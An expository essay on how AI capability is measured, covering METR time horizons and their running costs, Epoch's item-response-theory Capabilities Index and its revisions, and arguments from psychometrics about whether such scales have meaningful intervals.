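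Another objection is that models can learn a skill partially and may not learn new skills at a steady rate. The skills for month-long projects could take longer to learn because far fewer examples of such projects exist to train on.

Whether growth in time horizons eventually accelerates depends largely on why agents fail at long tasks. If they lack particular skills, they could in principle acquire them all. If they fail through random slips, each halving of the slip rate doubles the horizon but never makes it infinite. Repeated runs of the same task usually give the same result, as METR found with GPT-5, which suggests that missing skills matter more at the lengths tested so far. This makes an eventual acceleration more plausible but doesn't show when it would happen.

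### The cost of a longer horizon

Because the horizon is roughly proportional to 1/error, Fogelson and colleagues expect it to rise as a power of training compute. They cite Whitfill and colleagues, who found such a relationship in a 2025 analysis but inferred some of the horizons from benchmark scores.

If the horizon grew with compute at the Chinchilla exponent of 0.154, it would double only about every two years, even with effective compute growing tenfold a year. METR has measured doubling times of seven months and, more recently, about four months. Doubling every seven months with the same growth in compute would require an exponent of about 0.5. Compounding therefore explains why the trend is exponential, but something else must explain most of its speed.

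Longer reasoning is one candidate, given how much it helped in the running-sum experiment. Ord estimates in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that over seven years, models' parameter counts grew about 4,000-fold, while the tokens they generated per task grew about 100,000-fold. Reinforcement learning is another candidate, but it may be expensive. According to *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord finds that it scales much worse than pretraining or inference. For a related reason, *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending.

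In a December 2025 essay, Ord examined what agents cost to run for each hour of human work they replace. He used a METR chart that shows how several models' horizons rise with the budget for each task. People cost about $120 an hour, whatever the length of the task. The models' horizons at first rise faster than spending, then more slowly, and finally level off. Grok 4 cost 40 cents per hour of human work at its cheapest point and $13 at the start of its plateau. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so spending about 25 times as much per task made its horizon only 2.7 times as long. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half, where it still failed half the time.

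Ord saw moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising with each generation, which would put METR's trend further and further ahead of what is economical. He cautioned that the analysis covered few models and that METR had estimated the prices of o3 and GPT-5 from those of an older, more expensive model.

A later LessWrong post, *AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting …*, used records of individual runs to reach the opposite conclusion. When models succeeded at tasks near their 50% horizon, the run typically cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and this percentage showed no upward trend as horizons grew. Even with spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons had doubled about every three months since 2024.

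The post also explains why Ord's figures are so much higher. A model's horizon depends on its results across the whole test, including successes on tasks much longer than the horizon. Ord's method divides the budget needed for those long tasks by the shorter horizon. The post estimates that this overstates hourly costs by a factor of 9 to 64. GPT-5's successes on one- to two-hour tasks had a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

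Counting only successes makes AI look cheap, because models may succeed mainly on tasks that need little computation. Including failures raised the cost of several of OpenAI's reasoning models but still produced no upward trend. The post is therefore the better guide to whether rising running costs explain METR's trend, and it suggests they mostly don't. It doesn't contradict Ord's finding that each increase in budget helps a given model less.

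## The case for one ability score fitted to many tests

An ability score needs only test results that already exist, whereas measuring a time horizon takes hundreds of tasks and many hours of professionals' time. A single benchmark saturates too quickly to track progress for long, but before it does, many models have taken both it and a harder one. Their results show how much harder the second test is. Linking successive tests in this way can put every model and every test on one scale. The scale has no built-in maximum, because someone can always add a harder test.

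Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that item response theory comes from educational testing, where it allows comparisons between students who took different exams.

### The Rasch model

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest version in 1960. It gives each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty b, and sets the chance of a right answer at

p = σ(θ − b)

The log-odds of a right answer are then θ − b. When two people answer the same question, b cancels out, so the difference between their log-odds is the difference between their abilities. A person whose ability is one unit higher has 2.7 times the odds of a right answer on every question, so the comparison doesn't depend on which questions the examiner chose. Ho and colleagues compare scales of this kind, which rate tests as well as test-takers, to giving chess puzzles Elo ratings.

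Rasch's model assumes that success rises equally sharply with ability on every question. The two-parameter model drops this assumption and gives each question a discrimination as well as a difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same formula to whole benchmarks, with capability C, difficulty D and slope α:

score = σ(α(C − D))

A model scores 50% on a benchmark when its capability, C, equals the benchmark's difficulty, D. The slope, which is how steeply the score rises with capability, depends on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. The score rises slowly if the tasks range from easy to very hard, but if they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

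Epoch AI gives the example of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML consists of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at capability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at capability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

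ARC-AGI separates models sharply, but only if their capability is near its difficulty. WeirdML separates them less sharply over a wider range. With the extra parameter, though, the tests no longer have a single order of difficulty. In Rasch's model, a harder question is harder for everyone, but here ARC-AGI is harder than WeirdML for a model with a capability of 140 and easier for a model at 150.

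### Placing a model that took only one test

Suppose that models A and B take an easy test and a hard test, while model C takes only the hard one:

| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Estimated capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 73% | 5% | 1 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 2 |
| C | not taken | 73% | 3 |

We fix the scale's zero and unit by giving the easy test difficulty 0 and slope 1. A model's capability is then the log-odds of its score on that test, which is about 1 for A and about 2 for B.

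The hard test's slope and difficulty can be worked out from A's and B's scores on it. A's log-odds there are about −3 and B's about −1, so one unit of capability raises the log-odds by 2, which is the slope. B, at 2, is half a unit short of a 50% score, so the difficulty is 2.5. Model C's 73% on the hard test means log-odds of 1, which puts its capability half a unit above the difficulty, at 3. That is two units above A, which scored 73% on the easy test. The formula predicts that C would score 95% on the easy test.

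C's position depends on other models' results. If A had scored 8% on the hard test instead of 5%, the estimated slope would fall to about 1.4 and C's estimated capability would rise to about 3.4. This is why, as Epoch AI notes, a model's score can shift slightly when new results for other models come in. If no model had taken both tests, nothing would connect them, and C could be anywhere on the scale.

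### From 38 benchmarks to one scale

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the 6,802 in a complete table. They left out models with three or fewer scores, then searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduced the remaining scores. The search takes a few seconds. The resulting curves account for about 86% of the variation in scores.

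The fit does not use release dates or computing power, so the steady rise in the leading models' scores over time comes from the data rather than from an assumption in the method.

That rise also depended little on which tests were included. In 100 runs that each left out a random group of benchmarks, the median gain was 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark to set the scale's zero and unit also made little difference.

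They also looked for signs that developers train their models to do well on particular tests. Among benchmarks created since 2024, they compared those on which a leading developer had publicly reported a result with those on which none had. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about two and a half months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced a gap that large, so this is not good evidence of such training, though a comparison of so few benchmarks could easily miss a modest effect.

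The combined score also predicts METR's time horizons better than most single benchmarks do. It accounts for 85% of the variation in log horizon, compared with 75% for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and a median of 62% for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems, accounts for 97%, but on only about ten models.

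The method uses each benchmark's average score and ignores the individual questions, so MMLU, an older exam with about 16,000 questions, counts as one result. Splitting it into two similar halves would double its weight without adding information. The researchers also tried replacing the S-shaped curve with a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. The line fitted equally well, so the data do not establish that the S-shaped curve is correct, and the scale's equal steps depend on that curve.

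### What compute and better algorithms each add

Within a family of models that share the same algorithms and data, Ho and colleagues expected capability to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

C = k · ln F + b

Here k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. Plotted together, the models in the data also follow a roughly straight line. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each.

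| Family | k | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Rise in b per year | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5-fold |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4-fold |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20-fold |

The average k is 0.168, so a tenfold increase in compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. On this scale, every tenfold increase adds the same amount, which means each additional unit of compute adds less than the one before.

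Progress over calendar time is faster because algorithms also improve. With the average k, b rises by 0.297 a year among the leading models, so the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year. The leading models gain 0.55 units a year. Better algorithms would account for roughly 0.30 of that, and a 4.5-fold increase in training compute would add the other 0.25.

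The sixfold figure is very uncertain. The formula divides by k inside an exponent, so a small error in k changes the result a lot. Across the three families, the estimates run from no improvement to a 50-fold one. LLaMA 3.1 gives by far the fastest progress because it has the lowest k, and the researchers could not explain why its k is so low. They also assumed that better algorithms raise b but do not change k. If algorithms change k too, the savings depend on how much compute a developer uses, and there were too few models to test this.

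A compute saving depends less on the choice of scale than a capability gain does. It compares the compute that two models needed to reach the same level, and two models at the same level remain equal under any monotone transformation of the scale. Someone who rejects the scale's equal intervals can therefore still accept the comparison. Ho and colleagues tried to measure savings this way by looking for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute. This approach had the least data behind it, and its results ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. They considered these results less reliable than the estimates from the straight line.

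### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch's public index converts the raw results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. These two fixed points define the scale's zero and unit. If Epoch had chosen 0 and 100 for these models, every score x would become 5(x − 130). Claude Fable 5.2 would score 220 instead of 174, and GPT-6 Astra would score 195 instead of 169. The gap between those two models would grow from 5 points to 25, but Fable 5.2 would still be 1.2 times as far above GPT-5 as GPT-5 is above Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

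The index is meant to support comparisons like that last one. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Users can interpret a gap in points by comparing it with a familiar one. For example, OpenAI's o1-mini is about halfway from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on the raw scale. When the index launched, 5 points also corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. By that rule, Astra, which is 19 points above GPT-5, would have a horizon of about 32 hours. In METR's November results, which use a newer set of tasks, the best models have horizons of about a working week, so the rule has held up fairly well.

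In November 2026, Epoch changed the statistics behind the index. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) gives two aims for the change, which were to justify the uncertainty estimates better and to allow direct comparisons between models. The old method estimated a single best value for each capability, difficulty and slope. The new one estimates a range of plausible values for all of them together, with a probability for each. A model's published score is now the average of its range, with an interval that has a 90% chance of containing the true value if the formula is right.

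The revised method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and assumes that noise shrinks near the ends of the scale. The typical error at an expected score of 90% is 60% of its size at 50%, and at 99% it falls to a fifth of that size. Epoch AI treats the two anchor models as having no uncertainty, so every other model's uncertainty interval describes its position relative to them.

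Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the revision moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. The revision's main benefit is that Epoch can now give the probability that one model is better than another. Astra is 72% likely to be more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. Both figures depend on the assumption that "more capable" has a single meaning.

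Fable 5.2's score of 174, published in the same month, was a record and was higher than the earlier trend for reasoning models predicted. Bogaart and colleagues raise the possibility that AI systems are speeding up AI research, but point out that this is one model's score.

Epoch also publishes separate scores for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. It puts them on the same scale as the general index, so that a model with a mathematics score of 160 does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general score of 160. These scores can reverse the ranking. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, compared Astra with Fable 5.1 before the November revision:

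| Model | General | Mathematics | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | – | 167 |

Astra's mathematics score was the highest of any model. Its general score has since risen from 166 to 169, a larger change than most and about as large as the gap between the two models in software.

### Several abilities behind one number

Every slope in the formula is positive, so a model with higher capability should have a higher expected score on every test. If one model is better at coding and another at recognising images, one capability score per model cannot reproduce both results.

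Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its capability score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. They cite an analysis by Greg Burnham at Epoch, which found that two numbers account for most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to the general index. A high value on the second means strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. Burnham named it "Claudiness" because this profile is common among Claude models.

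An average can still be useful despite deviations of this size. The formula accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The same tasks tend to be hard for different AI models, perhaps because developers train them in similar ways on similar data.

People do not share that pattern. Most score almost perfectly on ARC-AGI's puzzles and close to chance on GPQA's science questions, while many AI models have done the reverse. In the late summer of 2026, researchers outside Epoch extended the index to deal with this. They added nine groups of human test-takers, from average people to committees of experts, and gave every test-taker four abilities in place of one:

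expected score = g + (1 − g) · σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + a₃θ₃ + a₄θ₄ − d)

Here g is the score from random guessing, such as 25% on a four-option exam, and d is the difficulty. The four θs are the test-taker's abilities, and each a is the benchmark's weight on one of them. Strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another, as when good algebra compensates for poor geometry on an exam. The researchers also tried a version in which a test requires all its abilities at once, but the calculation did not converge.

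The four abilities are named after the benchmarks that depend on them most. On scientific knowledge and reasoning, the best AI models had an 85 to 95% probability of being above each human group. Those tests largely reward broad recall, so the result doesn't mean the models were better scientists. On agentic work, meaning long tasks that require many actions, the models were about level with a skilled generalist. On abstract puzzles, they had probably surpassed average people but not experts. The fourth ability, performance on older question-and-answer tests, was a poor basis for comparison because nobody had run those tests on the newest models.

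The four-ability version predicted scores left out of the fit far better than a version with one ability, which is good evidence that people and AI models do not belong on a single scale. It also needed much stronger assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores existed, about six for each test-taker, and at first repeated runs produced different sets of abilities. The runs agreed only after the researchers required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything and favored fits in which each new model in a family improved on the last. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently on agentic work. Each model's exact position on the four abilities is therefore less certain than the finding that four abilities are closer to the truth than one.

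Another approach is to rate a question's difficulty from its content instead of inferring it from who succeeds. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 rubrics that describe what a question demands, such as reasoning or knowledge of a field. A language model uses each rubric to rate questions from level 0 to level 5 or higher. An AI model's ability on a rubric is the level at which it succeeds half the time, so its result is a profile of 18 numbers, each with a written description of what it means.

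In a test on 15 language models and 63 kinds of task, the ratings helped predict which questions a model would get right. They did better than predictors that learned directly from the text of the questions, especially on kinds of task that were new to the predictor. These scales also stay fixed when another model is released, because a question's difficulty no longer depends on test results. But they do depend on the rubrics and the rater. The rater has to decide whether a question is at level 3 or level 4, and a written rubric doesn't ensure that the step from level 3 to level 4 is as large as the step from level 2 to level 3.

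### When hard tests run out

An index without a maximum still needs tests that the best models sometimes fail. In 2025, Ho and colleagues found that the hardest benchmarks, including the research-level mathematics problems of FrontierMath Tier 4, were well beyond any model. OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 Astra* that its new model now scores 98% on Tier 4, 99.9% on the latest ARC-AGI puzzles and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

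Scores near 100% carry little information about how capable a model is. On a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, going from 50% to 51% adds a fifth of a point to the index, while going from 98% to 99% adds more than 3 points. A few lucky guesses or faulty questions can therefore change a leading model's implied capability as much as a real improvement would. If mistakes in the answer key keep a perfect model below 100%, the formula gives it a limited ability score.

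A perfect score causes a different problem, because log-odds at 100% are infinite. Epoch's method records 100% as 99.9%. With a slope of 0.21, this implies a capability 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty. If Epoch had chosen 99.99%, the same result would imply 44 points. Nothing in the data favours one limit over the other. Results on other tests pull the estimate back towards a plausible value, but the choice still matters. Tim H (2026) pointed this out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, within two weeks of the revision.

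Epoch AI limits the damage from tests that are too easy or too hard for a model by including the model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjustments such as correcting for guessing. As more tests saturate, fewer give the best models scores in that range, so the positions of those models depend increasingly on the few tests that still do. If these happen to be software tests, a model that is strong in software will look more capable in general.

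New tests help, but their difficulty is uncertain at first. When almost every model scores near zero, the results show that a test is hard but not how hard. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. When one model then does well on such a test, it may be much more capable than its predecessors, or the test may be easier than estimated. Only results from more models can show which is true, so the newest scores at the top of the index are the most likely to change.

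A second weakness is that most tests are tidier than real work, and harder benchmarks would not fix this. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. Even the two models at the top of the index fell short of the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

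## The case that no scale of AI capability has meaningful intervals

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for the research organisation Forethought, argued in August 2026 that no measure of AI capability can support comparisons between the sizes of gains. He disputes Epoch AI's claim that a rise from 100 to 110 on its index should be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. Lewis accepts that existing measures put AI systems in roughly the right order, but he objects to reading anything into the size of the gaps between them.

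Claims that progress is speeding up, slowing down or bringing diminishing returns require a scale with equal intervals. Lewis grants that several measures have equal intervals of something. A lead of 100 Elo points means the same odds of winning anywhere on the scale, and an hour is the same length whether it is added to a short task or a long one. But people who ask about AI progress rarely care about wins or hours for their own sake. They have to infer the skill behind the score, and then infer from that skill whatever they do care about. These steps usually preserve the order of the systems, but nothing ensures that they keep equal gaps equal.

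Suppose one pupil gets 6 out of 10 in a maths test and another gets 4. The better pupil has 50% more right answers and 2.25 times the odds of a right answer. Neither figure measures how much better that pupil is at maths. Sprinting speed has a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but the best player of a generation doesn't run ten times as fast as an average professional. Chess is the most favourable case for a meaningful scale, because being good at chess is nearly the same as winning. Even there, the best programs never lose to people, largely because they never make a clear mistake, but few people would call them infinitely better.

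On this view, every measure is an unknown increasing function of capability, so the scores of successive record-breaking models establish their order but not the shape of the curve. Suppose the record rises from 10 to 20, 30 and 40 over four years. One increasing function turns those values into 10, 11, 13 and 40, and another turns them into 10, 35, 39 and 40. All three series rank the models in the same order, but progress is steady in the first, accelerates in the second and slows in the third.

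### Minutes and points

METR's time horizon looks like the best candidate for an exception, since it has a true zero and a familiar unit. Lewis found that the logarithm of a model's horizon rises almost linearly with the plain share of METR's tasks that the model solves. Each doubling of the horizon corresponds to solving about 6 percentage points more of the tasks.

Perline, Wright and Wainer's *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement* points out that, in Rasch's model, a person's total number of right answers contains all the information the test gives about their ability. METR's statistical model is slightly different but has the same logistic form, and METR gives nearly every AI model the whole set of tasks. The total score therefore almost determines the fitted ability, which in METR's formula is the logarithm of the time horizon. As a result, a steady rise in total score appears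 as exponential growth in the horizon.

Lewis then considers what would follow if capability were proportional to the time horizon. Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes and Claude Opus 4.6 one of 719. The 426-minute increase exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one model update would be a larger advance than all previous progress in computing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would also be about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Measured in tasks solved, at 6 points per doubling of the horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is worth about 8 points.

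The argument doesn't depend on the figures for Opus 4.6, which are uncertain. On the 80% horizon, the step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 is only about 40% of the distance from zero to Opus 4.5. But in any steady exponential, each doubling adds as much as everything before it. The same is true if capability is a linear function of hours, because changing the unit or the zero point doesn't change the relative sizes of the steps. Only a nonlinear function such as a logarithm avoids the conclusion, and a logarithm turns the exponential into a straight line.

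Lewis suggests that the exponential mostly reflects how long people take over tasks. The time a person needs may grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them, and a less able person may take a constant multiple of that time. Research on how long people take over test questions fits this pattern, since the times are usually spread evenly around a typical value on a logarithmic scale. METR also found that its own engineers were about ten times as fast as hired professionals at tasks from METR's code. If this is right, a task's length depends on who does it, and a two-hour task would be a one-hour or four-hour task if METR had hired different people.

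He argues that METR's data fit a logarithmic scale and a scale in hours equally well. He does not claim to have proved that the logarithm is correct. Human intuitions about ability might be compressed, as hearing compresses loudness, and hours might be the correct scale.

### Natural units

Lizka Vaintrob had made a milder version of the argument in February 2026, about the typical benchmark, which gives a score for the fraction of a mixed collection of tasks solved. A benchmark's designers decide which tasks to include and how much each counts, and these choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others.

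On FrontierMath, which has about 300 problems in its main set, a model that gains 20 percentage points has solved about 60 more problems. It may have become better at mathematics in general, or it may have learned one technique that solves 60 similar problems. The score would be the same either way, so finding out requires looking at the problems. Even the order of two models can be unclear. One of Google's models seemed to solve more of the ordinary problems than another but fewer of the hardest ones.

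Vaintrob worried less about measures with natural units, such as the time that AI saves a worker, the profit an AI agent earns, or METR's horizon. She also trusted Elo ratings within a single game. Combining many benchmarks only slightly reassured her, because developers and test designers tend to make similar choices, so twenty benchmarks that show the same trend may provide only as much evidence as three independent ones.

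Vaintrob thinks a curve's shape is worth interpreting when it is measured in a natural unit such as hours. Lewis agrees, but only if the shape is read as a statement about hours. The reductio favours Lewis where the subject is capability, but it is no objection to using hours to find out how long a job one can hand over to an AI.

### Where an ability score gets its intervals

An ability score has no natural unit, and its intervals come from the link function. Here is how the same four rises in a score on a single test look under three different curves:

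| Rise in score | Logistic curve | Straight line | Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27% to 50% | 1.00 | 23 | 0.64 |
| 50% to 73% | 1.00 | 23 | 0.79 |
| 73% to 88% | 1.00 | 15 | 0.90 |
| 88% to 95% | 1.00 | 7 | 0.96 |

If each row is a year, progress in ability is steady under the logistic curve, slows under the straight line and speeds up under the Gompertz curve. All three are plausible. Epoch's index uses the logistic curve, Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with a floor and a ceiling fitted their data equally well, and Krajewski and colleagues used the Gompertz curve to relate accuracy to compute.

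The psychometrician Frederic Lord pointed out in 1975 that if an item response model fits a set of answers, one can replace every ability θ with any increasing function of θ, adjust the model's curves to match, and fit the answers exactly as well. For example, Rasch's model takes the Bradley–Terry form if one replaces ability θ and question difficulty b with e^θ and e^b, and it still predicts the same probability for every person and question. If θ rises by one unit a year, e^θ grows by a factor of about 2.7 a year, and no test result could show whether the ability is "really" growing linearly or exponentially.

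Epoch's formula picks out one scale from several tests by assuming that every benchmark's curve has the same shape, apart from a shift and a stretch. If someone replaced capability with its logarithm, the curves would no longer be shifted and stretched copies of one another. Lewis doubts that chess puzzles, science questions and coding tasks all relate to general capability through the same curve, and some benchmarks look more S-shaped than others on Epoch's charts. The data are too sparse to show whether the differences are real.

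The shared-curve assumption matters because designers build new benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so newer tests may be more sensitive to small gains than older ones were. Without it, the fit cannot be used to distinguish faster improvement in the models from greater sensitivity in the tests. Lewis thinks this kind of distortion may explain the apparent acceleration in 2024.

### Order and quantity

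Psychologists have argued over the same problem in human testing for decades. Michell (1997), in *Quantitative science and the definition of measurement in psychology*, holds that measurement involves showing that an attribute is a quantity and building a procedure to estimate how much of it there is. In Michell's view, psychologists built the procedures without showing that the attributes were quantities.

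*Is Psychometrics Pathological Science?* (Michell, 2008) sets out what must be shown before an attribute counts as a quantity. The attribute must have order, which means that of any two different levels, one is greater, and that a level greater than b is also greater than everything below b. Its levels must also add up, so that whenever a is greater than b, there is some third level c such that a = b + c, and these sums must obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Length meets these conditions, because one can lay two rods end to end. Psychological theories can sometimes explain why one question is harder than another, but not what would make the harder one require exactly twice the ability.

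Ability may still be a quantity. Michell calls it pathological that psychometricians assume it is one without testing the assumption or even noticing they have made it. His criticism would not apply to a researcher who stated the assumption and treated it as provisional.

Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004), in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, replied that the criticism applied to older methods of scoring tests but was largely irrelevant to item response theory. They drew on the Quine–Duhem thesis that scientists can never test a hypothesis in isolation, because every prediction depends on several assumptions. They argued that if an item response model fits the data, the assumption that ability is a quantity has passed the test along with the others. Michell (2004), in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error*, answered that they had misread Duhem and that his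 charge was against psychometricians, not their models.

The 2008 paper also argues, more practically, that a good fit is weak evidence, because test designers discard the questions that fit badly and with enough effort could assemble a test to fit almost any model. AI data give Michell some support. A straight line fitted Ho and colleagues' scores as well as the logistic curve did, so a good fit can't show that either one's intervals are right.

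Michell also describes a paradox in item response models, which get their intervals from people's inconsistency. The log-odds are finite only because people sometimes fail easy questions and pass hard ones. If a psychologist removed every distraction and lucky guess, so that each person passed every question up to their level and failed every question above it, the results would show only an order. Cleaner observations make measurements more precise in other sciences, but here they would make measurement impossible. Michell compares this to an astronomer who can see planets around a star only through haze.

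METR's repeated runs come close to this situation. Agents usually pass a given task every time or fail it every time, so a smooth curve of success against task length comes mainly from the variety of tasks at each length and much less from chance. Benchmark designers choose how varied their tasks are, which influences how many points a given improvement adds to the score.

### Intervals from order alone

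Abilities can't be laid end to end and added like lengths, but an interval scale may not require that. Temperature has one, even though mixing two cups of water at 20 °C doesn't produce water at 40 °C. In their 1964 theory of conjoint measurement, Luce and Tukey showed that order alone can yield an interval scale when an outcome depends on two factors, such as a person's ability and a question's easiness in a test. One arranges the success rates in a table, with a row for each person or group and a column for each question, and checks whether a single monotone transformation can turn every cell into a row number plus a column number. If one can, and some technical conditions hold, both sets of numbers are on interval scales.

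The theory can fail a test, which answers part of Michell's complaint. Take three AI models, A, B and C, and three benchmarks, X, Y and Z. Suppose A scores higher on Y than B does on Z, and B scores higher on X than C does on Y. If ability and easiness add up, then

A + Y > B + Z and B + X > C + Y

Adding the two inequalities and cancelling B and Y leaves A + X > C + Z, so A must score higher on X than C does on Z. This condition, called double cancellation, depends only on which scores are higher. Michell notes that many such comparisons are uninformative. If A is a better model than B and X is the easier test, A will score higher on X than B does on the harder test, whether or not ability is a quantity. The informative comparisons are between a better model on a harder test and a weaker model on an easier one.

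In Rasch's model the log-odds are ability plus easiness, so the model is a form of conjoint measurement that allows for chance. Perline and colleagues applied both methods to nine yes-or-no facts about 490 released prisoners, such as whether they had a job or had ever had parole revoked. One program assumed Rasch's logistic curve, while the other searched for the monotone transformation that came closest to making the table additive. Their estimates correlated at 0.997 for the prisoners and 0.985 for the nine facts, so the second program found almost the same intervals without assuming the logistic curve.

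That is the best evidence here that intervals can come from data, not only convention. It is incomplete, because in a stricter test the difficulty of six of the nine facts varied with the prisoners' overall score, which Rasch's model does not allow.

Epoch's index does not meet the conditions for this kind of measurement. Additivity requires the benchmarks to have the same order of difficulty for every model, but ARC-AGI and WeirdML swap places in that order as models improve. Researchers could select benchmarks with nearly equal slopes and fit a Rasch scale to those, but Lewis's objection would then apply. The scale would have equal intervals in the log-odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and its relation to anything else would be unknown.

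The models of the Dutch researcher Robert Mokken are at the other extreme. In 1971 he dropped the assumption of a particular curve. *A nonparametric approach to the analysis of dichotomous item responses* (1982) describes the resulting theory as resting on purely ordinal assumptions. The weaker of Mokken's models requires only that success never becomes less likely as ability rises, and the stricter one adds that the curves for different questions do not cross. These assumptions are much easier to believe, and they justify ranking people by their total scores, but they do not give the distance between any two people. A Mokken scale of AI models could show that GPT-5 is above GPT-4, but not whether that step was larger than the one before.

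### A reading gap that depends on the scale

Research on American schools shows that changing the scale can reverse a finding in practice. Economists had reported that black children started school only slightly behind white children in reading, and that the gap then widened quickly. *The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K–3* (Bond and Lang, 2013) examines how much of this widening depended on the scale of the tests.

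They began with an example in which four children take a test of three skills that are always learned in the same order. In one group, one child has none of the skills and the other has two. In the other group, one child has one skill and the other has two. A year later, each child has learned one more. If every skill counts equally, the gap between the groups is about 0.6 standard deviations in both years. If the second skill counts for almost nothing, the gap falls from 1.15 standard deviations to 0. If the second skill is the only one that counts for much, the gap grows from 0 to 1.15.

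Bond and Lang then took the reading scores of 11,414 children in a national survey and searched for smooth, order-preserving transformations with particular effects. The gaps below are in standard deviations:

| Scale | Start of kindergarten | End of third grade | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Chosen for least growth | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Chosen for most growth | 0.11 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
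| Chosen to predict later scores best | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.26 |

In another survey, the gap grew from 0.25 to 0.61 on the published scale but shrank from 0.24 to 0.06 on a different one, even though the children were in the same order on every scale.

The range is so wide partly because the two age groups hardly overlap. About 95% of the children starting kindergarten scored below the lowest-scoring third grader, so a transformation could stretch one group's scores and barely change the other's. Successive record-holding AI models don't overlap at all, which leaves even more freedom to rescale their scores separately.

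After Bond and Lang controlled for family background, the gap at the start of kindergarten was close to zero on all four scales. So a scale without secure intervals can still support a conclusion about sizes, provided that the conclusion also holds on other plausible scales.

### What survives the argument

A check of this kind supports the broad trend in Epoch's index. Lewis, who regards the choice of curve as a fairly minor problem, found that the index scores and the models' ranks correlated at about 0.97. This answers the worry that the logistic curve created the long rise, but small differences between neighbouring models still depend on the choice of curve.

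Ranks depend on how many models companies release. A developer that splits one large improvement into a hundred small releases adds a hundred places to the ranking instead of one. So if ranks and scores produce nearly the same chart, a straight line on that chart is poor evidence that capability rose in equal steps.

Agreement between different measures could be stronger evidence. In Epoch's formula, a benchmark's slope cancels out when one gap in log-odds is divided by another, so if the gap between models A and B is twice the gap between B and C on one benchmark, it should be twice as large on every benchmark. Consistent ratios across very different tests would be evidence for the shared curve that Lewis doubts. The known link between ability scores and time horizons is weaker evidence, because both depend on how many tasks a model solves and both use a logistic curve. It also relates one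 scale to the logarithm of the other, so it cannot show which of the two scales capability follows.

One reply to the claim that an unknown transformation makes intervals meaningless is that temperature intervals had meaning before anyone could measure them properly. Early thermometers had limited ranges, since mercury freezes and alcohol boils, and the two liquids gave systematically different readings between fixed points. Scientists improved their instruments and theories together until thermodynamics gave them a scale that did not depend on any liquid.

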